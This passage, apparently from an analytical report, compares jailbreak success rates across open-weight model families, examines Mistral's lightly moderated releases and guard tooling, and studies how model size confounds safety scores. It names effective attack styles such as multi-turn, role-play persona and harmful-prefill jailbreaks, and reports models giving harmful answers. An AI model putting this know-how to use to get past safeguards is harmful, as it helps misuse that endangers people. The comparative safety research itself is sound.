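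The result depends heavily on the tuning. Before tuning, attacks succeeded more often against Mistral (24.1%) than against Llama (21.4%) or Gemma (15.7%). With prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-14B instead, Mistral again had the highest rate of the three, although the differences were small. Mistral also failed in more risk categories under its own tuned attacks, with at least one successful jailbreak in 71% of them, compared with 48% for Llama.

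Sampling error is also large. With 169 attacks per setting, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models with rates near 50% is about 10.7 points, assuming independent samples. Mistral's 10.3-point lead over Gemma falls within that margin, and its 11.5-point lead over Llama is only just outside it. Wu and colleagues averaged repeated runs but give no error bars.

The table lists the Gemma model as Gemma-3-9B-IT, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a member of the Gemma 3 family, but Google doesn't appear to have released a Gemma 3 model of that size. Its nine-billion-parameter model belongs to Gemma 2, so the entry may be an older model with the wrong label.

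Mistral's advantage disappears among larger models. Under attacks tuned against each model, Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had an average ASR of 56.0%, compared with 29.8% for Gemma 3 27B and 20.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. But Qwen2.5-32B's lead depends on the form of attack. Under the prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-14B, its ASR was 56.5%, the highest of the three and slightly above Mistral Small's 55.8%.

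### DeepSeek and the choice of comparison

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST (2025) reports that R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, and ran model weights locally rather than using the developers' hosted services.

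A difference of 86 points is too large to be explained by sampling error or any plausible judge error. But the evaluation included no Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral models, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with the other four families. In the Cisco tests, DeepSeek V3.1 also did worse in conversation than OpenAI's open model, by 40 points, but it did better than Qwen, Llama and Mistral. If CAISI had tested Llama 3.3, it might have found rates near 94% there too. That would mean that OpenAI and Anthropic had unusually strong defenses and that DeepSeek was an ordinary open-weight developer.

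Like Cisco and Huawei, the American government has an interest in the outcome of its own tests. NIST presents the jailbreak result alongside findings on Chinese Communist Party narratives and on the growing use of Chinese models. The government's interest makes the choice of reference models more important, though it is no reason to doubt the measurements.

Relying on one jailbreak can also mislead, because it may happen to work especially well on one developer's models. CAISI used a better design in its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, though for a different kind of test, in which attackers try to hijack a model that acts on a user's behalf. It took 31 public attacks, used a separate set of tasks to find the most effective one for each model, and then measured success rates.

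DeepSeek's results also depended on how testers accessed the model. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 on AdvBench through two of the company's interfaces. With no attack added, the model gave harmful responses to 1.7% of the prompts through a chat interface and 40.6% through a text-completion interface. With the reasoning-style attack, the rates were 59.6% and 93.5%. Google's closed models Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had rates of 75.8% and 83.9% under the same type of attack, so DeepSeek's model was safer than both through the chat interface and less safe than both through the text-completion interface.

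### Placings across the studies

The next table ranks the five families within each test, with 1st as the safest. Most entries are attack success rates, where lower is better. The entries for Deniz and colleagues are scores out of 100, where higher is better, and come from the model in each family with the best overall score. The entries for Wu and colleagues are averages over all the models they tested in each family, large and small. A dash means the comparison gives no result for that family.

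| Test | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, single-turn | 2nd (15.3%) | 1st (12.7%) | 3rd (16.7%) | 4th (18.1%) | 5th (22.0%) |
| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | 1st (25.9%) | 3rd (86.2%) | 4th (87.0%) | 2nd (79.7%) | 5th (92.8%) |
| Li and colleagues, worst attack, 13 families | Top three | Top three (Qwen3-Next) | In neither group | Bottom three (R1 distilled) | Bottom three (v0.3) |
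| Deniz and colleagues, jailbreak robustness | 2nd (73.6) | 1st (99.5) | 4th (47.8) | 3rd (51.8) | – |
| Deniz and colleagues, safety alignment | Joint 1st (97.4) | 4th (85.6) | 3rd (94.1) | Joint 1st (97.4) | – |
| Wu and colleagues, new prompts before tuning | 1st (14.7%) | 2nd (15.9%) | 3rd (18.3%) | – | 4th (22.9%) |
| Wu and colleagues, tuned on each model | 2nd (39.3%) | 1st (38.1%) | 3rd (43.6%) | – | 4th (49.6%) |
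| Wu and colleagues, tuned on Qwen2.5-14B | 2nd (38.2%) | 4th (47.6%) | 1st (35.4%) | – | 3rd (43.7%) |
| NIST, common jailbreak | – | – | – | 94%, against 8% for US reference models | – |

Gemma is first or second in every test that ranks it. It also did better than Mistral in all six tests that include both, the most stable result in the table. These six results are not all independent, since three come from one study and start from the same prompts. The averages by Wu and colleagues also mix model sizes, and Gemma's include the doubtful nine-billion-parameter entry. Without that entry, Gemma would move from second to first on the attacks tuned to each model and keep its other places. Some individual models are exceptions. For example, Mistral 7B did better than the Gemma model under tuned attacks, although the difference is within the margin of error.

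Llama placed third or fourth in six of the seven tests that ranked it, and first only on prompts tuned on a Qwen model. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly against jailbreaks in both studies that tested it, with a multi-turn attack success rate of 87% in one and a score of 47.8 in the other. It scored much better on safety alignment, at 94.1, which suggests that the model is weak mainly against disguised requests and long conversations.

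DeepSeek's rankings are harder to interpret because the studies tested very different models under its name: V3.1, the original R1, R1-0528, and small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had retrained. These models mostly did poorly against jailbreaks, but they didn't consistently rank below Llama.

Qwen came first in three tests and last of the families tested in two. Some of this inconsistency comes from grouping different products under one name, since Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 are separate models and the newer ones are often better. But even a single model can do well on some attacks and badly on others. Qwen3-32B had the lowest single-turn attack success rate of the five families, but its rate in multi-turn conversation was 86%. Qwen3.5-9B resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in one study, while more than a third of those in another succeeded. Averaging more tests would therefore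 make Qwen's score steadier without making it more informative.

The first premise therefore holds only in part. Many of the differences are much too large to be due to chance, and they are stable enough to show that Gemma models have usually resisted harmful requests better than Mistral models. They don't support a ranking of all five families, and Qwen's place is the least settled. Qwen does better than Gemma in some large, recent tests and worse in others, so the results could be used to argue either that Alibaba invests more in safety than Google or that it invests less.

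## Mistral's lightly moderated releases

Mistral's models usually rank near the bottom of the comparisons. For about two years, the company's own documentation described its open models as not trained for safety, which makes Mistral a good case for checking what a poor score reflects.

### The release of Mistral 7B

In September 2023 Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter. File-sharing software uses such links to download files from other people's computers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, nobody could withdraw the model once users were sharing copies.

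Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, published 178 prompts with the model's answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse. It refused some requests, but not very consistently. When asked how to beat one's wife, it refused and recommended a therapist, but it answered a question about attacking a woman in the street.

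Röttger objected mainly to what Mistral had left out of its announcement, telling 404 Media that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He said Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them, and that it should have been explicit from the start if it wanted to share an unmoderated model. He thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about safety, especially when it presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests its model and keeps the results private from one that never tests, though the first has put more effort into safety.

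After Röttger's tweets, Mistral added a note to its release page. In it, the company called Mistral 7B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism" and said it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. 404 Media found that Mistral had added a similar note on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only after the release.

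404 Media's article names the base model, while Mistral's note is about the Instruct model. Base models don't normally refuse requests, so the refusals that 404 Media describes suggest that at least some of the answers came from Instruct, but the article doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

Mistral's own paper, *Mistral 7B* by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, confirms that the company put little work into Instruct. The paper describes the model as a "simple and preliminary demonstration", fine-tuned on public instruction datasets without proprietary data. The model's scattered refusals may therefore come from examples that other people had put into those datasets.

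In their safety evaluation, Jiang and colleagues used a four-sentence system prompt that tells the model, among other things, to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests they tried. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. They give no figure for the same requests without the prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But if four sentences could produce refusals this reliably, the model behaves poorly by default partly because Mistral left the prompt off, and not only because it did too little safety training.

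Turning on the safety prompt lowered Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality with a maximum score of 10, from 6.84 to 6.58. Jiang and colleagues advertised that their model surpassed Llama 2 13B Chat, whose official score was 6.65, so Mistral would have lost its lead on this benchmark with the prompt on. Keeping that lead is a plausible commercial reason for leaving the prompt optional, though the scores don't prove it was the company's reason.

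Mistral's developers were also concerned about over-refusal. With each company's safety prompt on, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, while Mistral 7B explained it correctly. With the prompts off, both models answered.

### The "not tuned for safety" statement

Mistral soon extended the note about Mistral 7B to its open models in general. The company wrote that they were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted to "empower users to test and refine moderation based on their use cases". Anyone who wanted a safer model could follow a tutorial on adding guardrails. The wording dates from December 2023 at the latest, when *Mixtral8x7B* (2023), a set of notes on a later Mistral model, reproduced it. An older documentation page, Mistral AI's *Open-weight models*, also included it, and Mistral AI's *Model weights* still did in October 2025.

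The October 2025 page then lists the models available for download, including Mistral Large 2 and Mistral 7B v0.3. Anyone who read the page could have predicted these two models' poor results in the Cisco and Huawei tests. The tests still added some information, since Mistral Large 2 gave no harmful answer to 78% of Cisco's single-turn prompts. A model can evidently learn a good deal of refusal behavior even if its developer doesn't claim to have trained it for safety.

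By October 2026 the sentence was missing from the equivalent page, Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, which describes Mistral Large 4 and the other current models and has a separate category for moderation and safety models. Mistral may have begun to train its open models for safety, or it may only have rewritten the page. It seems to have kept the idea behind the sentence in some form. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 still makes deployers primarily responsible for safety controls specific to their use.

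### Moderation outside the model

Mistral's earliest alternative to trained refusals was the four-sentence safety prompt, which customers of its hosted service could switch on with a single setting. Mistral AI claims in *Safe Prompt* that its models declined every adversarial request it tested with the prompt. It has since deprecated the setting and recommends a newer system.

In November 2024, a little over a year after the torrent release, Mistral introduced a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories of sensitive content. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes such guardrails as critical to protecting products built on Mistral's models, and adds that the same service moderates Le Chat, the company's chatbot. By November 2026, Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* listed eleven categories, including jailbreaking attempts. Customers can send the service any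 text, including a model's answers, and decide what to do with the scores. They can also attach Custom Guardrails to their requests, choose a threshold for each category, and have the system block a request before it reaches the model. Custom Guardrails check only the model's input, so they won't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

Both are optional because, according to Mistral, different industries need different levels of protection. It gave much the same reason for not tuning the models.

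Shieldstral, a guard model with three billion parameters, takes the idea further. Most guard models come with a fixed list of harm categories, but in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), published on August 4, the company argues that there is no single "correct" list. The same text might be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. With Shieldstral, the deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and can add instructions on context and strictness. The model then computes

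score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

where y and n are its raw scores for answering "yes" and "no". If the two are equal, the result is 0.5. The deployer decides how high the score has to be before the software blocks something.

Building Shieldstral took safety work that, as with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, doesn't show in tests of the main models alone. Mistral converted public safety datasets with incompatible labels into one format. It also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each new version broke one rule but not a closely related one, which taught Shieldstral to tell similar policies apart. Mistral says Shieldstral matches or outperforms open guard models up to seven times its size, though Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* cautions that this claim rests on benchmarks Mistral ran itself.

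ROOST, which maintains a collection of open safety models, writes that most of the open-weight safety models added to its collection or released to developers in 2026 also let the deployer supply the policy. But these tools work only if the deployer chooses to use them. Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral, so users have to run it themselves (Mistral AI, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*), and someone who downloads a Mistral model to write malware has no reason to run it.

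Mistral could reply that such a person could also remove trained refusals. That is a fair point about determined attackers, but a weaker one about the many people who use a model without modifying it, including teenagers and people in crisis. They would get a default refusal but might not be covered by an optional classifier.

### Filtering the training data

Mistral has also claimed to filter harmful data before training. It made the claim for the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. For that edition, 14 companies, including Mistral for the first time, prepared reports on their own flagship models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024).

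If the claim is true, refusal tests could easily fail to detect the effort. Filtering may leave a model without the knowledge to help with a dangerous task, but it doesn't teach the model to decline. Because HarmBench counts even useless answers as successful attacks, a well-filtered model that gives bad advice on making a weapon would score the same as an unfiltered one that gives good advice.

The claim came from Mistral itself. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition of the index, quotes the company's position that it doesn't "communicate on our training datasets". Without the data or a description of the filter, outsiders can't tell what Mistral removed or how much work that took.

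### The Pixtral image models

Mistral's Pixtral models accept images as well as text. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) tested Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large and found them 40 times more prone than comparison models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also more prone to produce child sexual exploitation material. Enkrypt AI sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results.

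A multiple of 40 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. No rate can exceed 100%, so the comparison models produced weapons content in at most 2.5% of tests. When the lower rate is that small, a few answers more or less can halve or double the multiple, so the result is much stronger evidence that Mistral's models produced more of this content than of how much more they produced.

A later study used people as judges, which avoids the problems with judge models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a study from the data company Appen, had 26 experienced testers write 726 adversarial prompts. Half were text only, and the other half combined text with an image. Ford and colleagues sent them to four models, later sent the same prompts to another model from each developer, and had human raters score how harmful the answers were. The raters didn't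 know which model had written what. The overall attack success rates were:

| Developer | Phase 1 model | ASR | Phase 2 model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |

Pixtral did worst both times, by more than 20 points. With 726 prompts per model, sampling error would explain a difference of only about 5 points, so the gap between Mistral and Alibaba is real for these prompts. Qwen also usually did better than Mistral in the text-only comparisons.

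Mistral's improvement of seven points is much less certain. Ford and colleagues treat Pixtral Large as the successor to Pixtral 12B, but the version numbers in Mistral's documentation put the two models only two months apart, in September and November 2024. Pixtral Large is also about ten times the size, so the difference between their results is weak evidence that Mistral's safety work improved over time. The two phases also used different panels of raters, with 17 people in the first and 12 in the second. Ford and colleagues give Pixtral 12B's success rate on image prompts as 72% in one place and 61% in another. The overall rate of 62% fits the lower figure.

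Pixtral Large also refused slightly less often than Pixtral 12B, even though its answers were less harmful overall. It would have looked slightly less safe if judged by refusals alone.

Ford and colleagues tested all the models through their developers' hosted services. They acknowledge that they couldn't see whether those services added moderation, so they don't attribute the differences between models to how the developers trained them. Mistral's service applies moderation only if the customer switches it on. If the testers left it off and other developers' services had hidden filters, they compared Mistral's model alone with other models plus their filters.

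Mistral can't easily argue that it left decisions about child safety to deployers, because it has committed to releasing generative models only after training and evaluating them for child safety. Yet its documentation listed both Pixtral models among those "not tuned for safety". Both statements can be true if Mistral did tune the models for child safety and the documentation didn't mention it. In that case, Enkrypt AI's findings suggest that the tuning didn't work very well.

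### Later Mistral models

The Huawei study has the clearest sign of improvement. Li and colleagues report that the attack success rate of Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, from December 2025, was "reduced by 40.2%" compared with Mistral 7B v0.3. They take this as a sign that Mistral, like Alibaba and the maker of the GLM models, was putting more emphasis on safety in 2025.

They don't say whether the rate fell by 40.2% of the older model's rate or by 40.2 percentage points. If the older rate had been 80%, the newer one would be 47.8% on the first reading and 39.8% on the second. Either would be a large improvement. But the newer model is twice the size, and the two were released closer together than Li and colleagues suggest, because they date v0.3 to September 2023, when Mistral released v0.1.

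The improvement also depended on how Mistral trained each model. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral trained to reason at length was consistently less safe than the Instruct version. Li and colleagues did not find this pattern in any of the other twelve families. Any company-wide safety program Mistral had adopted by then did not protect the two models equally.

Role-play remained a weakness. One role-play jailbreak in the Huawei study succeeded on every prompt against both Ministral-3-14B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B, which is from one of the safest families. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mistral models released between December 2025 and May 2026, including a Large and a Medium model, failed to refuse harmful requests presented through even a naive persona, although their default safety had "hardened a bit". A forum post is weaker evidence than a large controlled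 comparison, but both suggest that Mistral's newer models handle plain requests better and that their safeguards are still easy to bypass. None of these tests includes Mistral Large 4, the current flagship, so they can't show whether the improvement continued.

### Little effort, deliberate choice or limited means

Mistral almost certainly put little effort into teaching its early models to refuse, since it described Instruct as a quick demonstration and its open models as not tuned for safety. Inferring low effort from a poor score is therefore correct here, at least for refusal training. It would be wrong to extend that inference to all of Mistral's safety work, which by 2026 included a moderation service and a guard model, though how much Mistral spent on them is unknown.

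The main evidence that Mistral chose light moderation deliberately is its consistency. In a blog post published with Mistral 7B, it called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias", and 404 Media found it hard not to read the release as an ideological statement. For years afterwards, the company gave the same reason for leaving moderation to deployers, and it built tools that fit this approach. However, the warning that the model had no moderation came only after Röttger's criticism, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The pattern of refusals in 2023 also counts against it, because a company with a considered policy would probably not want its model to refuse one question about violence against women and answer another. Enkrypt AI found the Pixtral models weakest on weapons of mass destruction and the exploitation of children, and even a very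 permissive policy is unlikely to allow help with either.

Mistral was also a small company competing with Meta and Google. 404 Media put its value at $260 million when it released Mistral 7B. It may have spent its limited money on making a good model first and turned to safety once it had customers who asked for it. The moderation service of 2024, the safer Ministral of 2025 and Shieldstral in 2026 fit that sequence, but they would also fit a company that was merely keeping up while the whole industry improved. Limited money can't explain everything, because turning on a four-sentence safety prompt by default would have cost almost nothing. It would have lowered a benchmark score by a few tenths of a point, and leaving it off reflects Mistral's priorities as much as its budget.

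These explanations overlap, and the most likely account of the 2023 release combines them: a young company did little safety training, and its views on censorship made that easy to justify. It is less clear which explanation fits the later models, but testers could gather some of the evidence that would help answer this.

Le Chat would be a good place to start, because Mistral deploys it and has to moderate it itself. Testers could send the same harmful requests to Le Chat, to the bare model behind it, and to the chatbots of comparable companies. If Mistral prefers to moderate in the product, Le Chat should do about as well as its rivals even where the bare model does much worse. If Le Chat also does badly, Mistral's talk of leaving moderation to deployers would look more like an excuse. Testers could also compare Mistral's hosted models with Custom Guardrails on and off.

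Results by topic would also help show whether Mistral's light moderation is deliberate or the result of neglect. If it is deliberate, the models should firmly refuse requests involving child exploitation and weapons but rarely refuse to write insults or adult fiction. Refusals that change with the wording of a request, as they did in 2023, would suggest neglect.

Testing whether limited means explain Mistral's light moderation requires information about the company. If they do, the share of its staff and computing power that Mistral gives to safety should have risen as it grew, and other developers of similar size should have released similarly unguarded models. Internal documents from before September 2023 could show whether anyone at Mistral had decided to leave moderation to deployers before Röttger published his prompts.

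## Model size

The smallest model in the Cisco tests was a Gemma model with one billion parameters, and one of the largest was a Mistral model with 123 billion. The Gemma model gave harmful answers in 26% of conversations and the Mistral model in 93%. Chang and colleagues attributed Gemma's low rate to Google's alignment work. But the gap is evidence of how much effort the developers put into safety only if the difference in size alone doesn't explain it.

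### Two opposite effects

A larger model may have a lower ASR because it is better at recognizing what a request is for. Or it may have a higher ASR because it is better at following complicated instructions, including those that disguise a harmful request, and at writing answers detailed enough for a judge to call harmful. A small model can pass the same test because it misunderstands the attack and gives a harmless answer, rather than because of its safety training.

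A simple formula separates the two effects:

ASR = u × c

where u is the share of harmful requests that the model understands well enough to answer, and c is the share of those with which it complies. Take three invented models. The small and medium ones comply with 60% of the harmful requests they understand, and the large one complies with 20%. All three understand plain requests, so their ASRs there are 60%, 60% and 20%. With disguised requests, the small model understands 40%, the medium one 90% and the large one nearly all, which gives ASRs of 24%, 54% and 20%. The medium model now looks the least safe. The small one looks almost as safe as the large one, although its safety training is no better than the medium model's.

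### Size within families

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer helps isolate the effect of size, because those models differ less in other ways. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues compared sizes within six model families, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and four attack methods. They found that the attack success rate hardly changed with size within a family but varied widely between families, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. If that were generally true, size would be a minor problem when inferring developers' safety efforts from test scores.

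Mazeika and colleagues found one exception, copyright, where the largest models had higher attack success rates. A copyright attack succeeds only if the model outputs the protected text, and they suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce it. For everything else, they counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the task, which hides most differences in competence.

Li and colleagues also found no general relation between size and safety across their 32 models. But within most families, including Qwen, Llama and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, the larger models were more vulnerable. Gemma showed the opposite trend, but only two Gemma models support it. The scoring rule may have contributed to these results. The worst-case ASR usually came from an attack that places a harmful opening in the model's answer, and a more capable model may be better at continuing it.

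Whether the larger of two models does better on a safety test can depend on whether they reason before answering. On SorryBench, without any of the added reasoning-style attacks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly (7.0% against 8.8%) but clearly worse when both reasoned first (21.9% against 15.6%).

In November 2026, Pal reported that vulnerability falls steeply with size. The twelve models in this test of plain and jailbroken requests ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Small models often gave incoherent replies, which a judge might wrongly count as harmful, so Pal also subtracted the share of such replies from the jailbreak ASR as a stress test. These are the results for the ten open-weight models:

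| Model | Parameters | Plain ASR | Jailbreak ASR | After subtracting incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
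| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

The two smaller Qwen models differ fourteenfold in size but by less than one point in ASR. Nearly all of the drop in ASR comes between 7 and 72 billion parameters for Qwen, and between 3 and 70 billion for Llama. Pal also switched from local copies to hosted services between those sizes. Pal writes that running one model both ways would be the decisive check, but didn't do it. Size may therefore not be the whole cause of the drop.

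Two models don't fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the jailbreak ASR of the Llama and Gemma models closest to it in size. Mixtral, a Mistral model, did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token, and its ASR roughly fits the trend for a model of that smaller size. It is also the oldest model in the test, so its age could instead explain its poor result.

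Pal looked for a cause inside two of the small models by recording their internal activity on 120 paired examples of refusal and compliance. When jailbreaks disguised the requests, the distance between the activity for refusal and for compliance fell from 6.8 to 4.0 standard deviations in Phi-3.5-mini and from 1.6 to 0.4 in the half-billion-parameter Qwen, where the two became almost indistinguishable. A very small model may therefore interpret a disguised request correctly but lack a clear internal signal to refuse it. Two models are too few to establish this, and Phi is more than seven times the size of the Qwen.

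Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested some of the same models and ranked them differently. They asked 59 models of up to five billion parameters 70 harmful questions, both plain and under eleven attack methods, and judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. With a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks, Llama 3.2 had an ASR of 7.4% at one billion parameters and 16.9% at three billion. Pal's jailbreaks had given 65.6% and 53.8%, so the larger model was safer in Pal's study but less safe in this one. Phi-3.5-mini also lost the advantage it had in Pal's study, with an ASR of 28.0%. The two studies used different jailbreaks, judges and sampling settings, and Pal compressed the models. Any of these differences could explain the results, but hosting can't, because Pal ran both Llama models locally.

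Wu and colleagues tested more sizes per family than the other studies, and their results rise and then fall. This table gives the average ASR under attacks that they tuned separately on each model:

| Family | About 1 billion | 3–4 billion | 7–9 billion | 11–14 billion | 24–32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.8% | 38.4% | 52.8% (doubtful entry) | 57.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 25.2% | 37.4% | 54.0% | 57.8% | – |
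| Qwen2.5 | 15.6% | 43.5% | 50.6% | 60.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6% | 45.2% | 63.4% | – | 37.9% |
| Mistral | – | – | 42.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% |

For Gemma and both Qwen generations, the middle sizes are the most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at both parsing complex attacks and inferring malicious intent, but they didn't test this. Gemma already showed the pattern before any tuning, with an ASR of 6.4% at one billion parameters, 22.4% at 12 billion and 12.2% at 27 billion. Vulnerability doesn't always rise steadily up to the middle sizes, though. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which the table leaves out, averaged 33.0%, about twice the average of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

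For most of the size range in this table, a model's size affects the ASR more than its developer does. In the three families with both sizes, the ASR is 33 to 44 points higher at 11 to 14 billion parameters than at about one billion. Within each of these size groups, the families differ by less than 10 points. Comparing one developer's smallest model with another's 12-billion-parameter model would therefore mostly measure size. The families differ clearly only in the largest group, where Mistral does much worse than Gemma and both generations of Qwen.

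### Plain requests and disguised ones

Differences between attacks explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and ASR, which is 1 if larger models always have higher ASRs, −1 if they always have lower ones, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. Averaged over all attacks, the correlation was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. For AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that disguise harmful requests in long, readable text, it was 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to be easier to attack.

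For the StableLM 2 chat models, made by Stability AI, whether the larger model appeared safer depended on the test. On plain requests it was much safer, with an ASR of 18.6% for the version with 12 billion parameters and 75.7% for the one with 1.6 billion. Under AutoDAN it was less safe, with an ASR of 85.7%, compared with 65.7% for the smaller model.

The smallest models provide the best evidence that some low scores come from incapacity. MobiLlama, with half a billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 52.9% of plain requests, so it had little resistance to harmful requests. Yet Crescendo, an attack that builds up gradually over a conversation, succeeded against it only 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues also had a model score how relevant each answer was to the harmful goal. The families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, which suggests they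 had lost track of the request.

Larger models don't always do better on plain requests either. In the first generation of Hugging Face's SmolLM models, the attack success rate on plain requests rose from 48.6% at 135 million parameters to 71.4% at 1.7 billion. A model with only 135 million parameters may be too weak to answer even a plain question.

When small models comply with harmful requests, their answers are often of little use. Wang and colleagues found that most of the more vulnerable model families repeated themselves heavily, while the two larger models used for comparison, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, rarely did. HarmBench's classifier can still count a repetitive answer as a success because it checks whether the model attempted the harmful task. If the classifier required usable detail, small models would look safer and the apparent safety benefit of size would shrink.

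Other researchers' results only partly fit this pattern. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which Pal cites, tested DeepSeek's distilled models with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request. GCG succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), whom Pal also cites, found that most small models are weaker than large ones, and that safety is more closely related to size under jailbreaks than under plain requests, which is the reverse of the StableLM result. They used five single-message attacks, and if small models could easily follow these, poor comprehension would have given them little protection.

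Larger models usually do better on plain requests, except among the very smallest models. Attacks that demand a lot of comprehension tend to work better as models grow, at least up to about 14 billion parameters. The studies' results conflict on how size affects fixed jailbreaks that even a small model can follow. An analyst can't correct for size by subtracting a fixed number of points per billion parameters, because that would adjust scores in the wrong direction for some attacks.

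### The one-billion-parameter Gemma

Gemma 3 1B, the Gemma model in the Cisco comparison, was also one of the 59 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Its ASR was 22.9% on plain requests and 44.3% under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. Under Crescendo, Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR of 47.1%, Qwen3-1.7B had 38.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had retrained had 18.6%. With 70 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two rates is about 16 points, so the differences among Gemma, Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. Gemma had a large lead in the Cisco conversations, but it had no such lead over models of its own size.

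Size doesn't fully explain the Cisco result, however. Under Crescendo, Qwen3-14B had an ASR of 45.7%, almost the same as the much smaller Gemma's. But in the Cisco tests, Qwen3-32B's multi-turn ASR was 60 points higher than Gemma's. Cisco used five conversational strategies, and some of them may require more comprehension than Crescendo does.

A low ASR can be misleading, as Gemma 3 270M shows. It has about a quarter as many parameters as the 1B model, and it had the lowest average ASR of all 59 models. AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive never succeeded against it, but they succeeded 87.1% and 92.9% of the time against the 1B model. Google is unlikely to have given its smallest model far better safety training than the next size up. More likely, the 270M model couldn't follow the attacks.

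The 92.9% also makes lack of ability a weaker explanation for the 1B model's results, because a model that is vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive can evidently follow an elaborate prompt. It might still fail to connect a new request with several earlier messages in a conversation.

The same model can also look much worse in a different test format. In a 2026 hospital-robot test, Gemma 3 1B broke the rules on over 80% of direct harmful instructions. The instructions weren't disguised or spread over a long conversation, so the model couldn't pass by failing to understand an attack. Developers usually train refusals on chat requests, which are very different from robot control, so the result may not be good evidence about chat. Still, if Gemma fails this often on direct instructions to a robot, its developer's alignment work can't be as strong as its multi-turn score suggests.

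Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast between how often a model failed and how many risk categories it failed in. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest average attack success rate of the Gemma models they tested, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 84% of the risk categories, compared with 49% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

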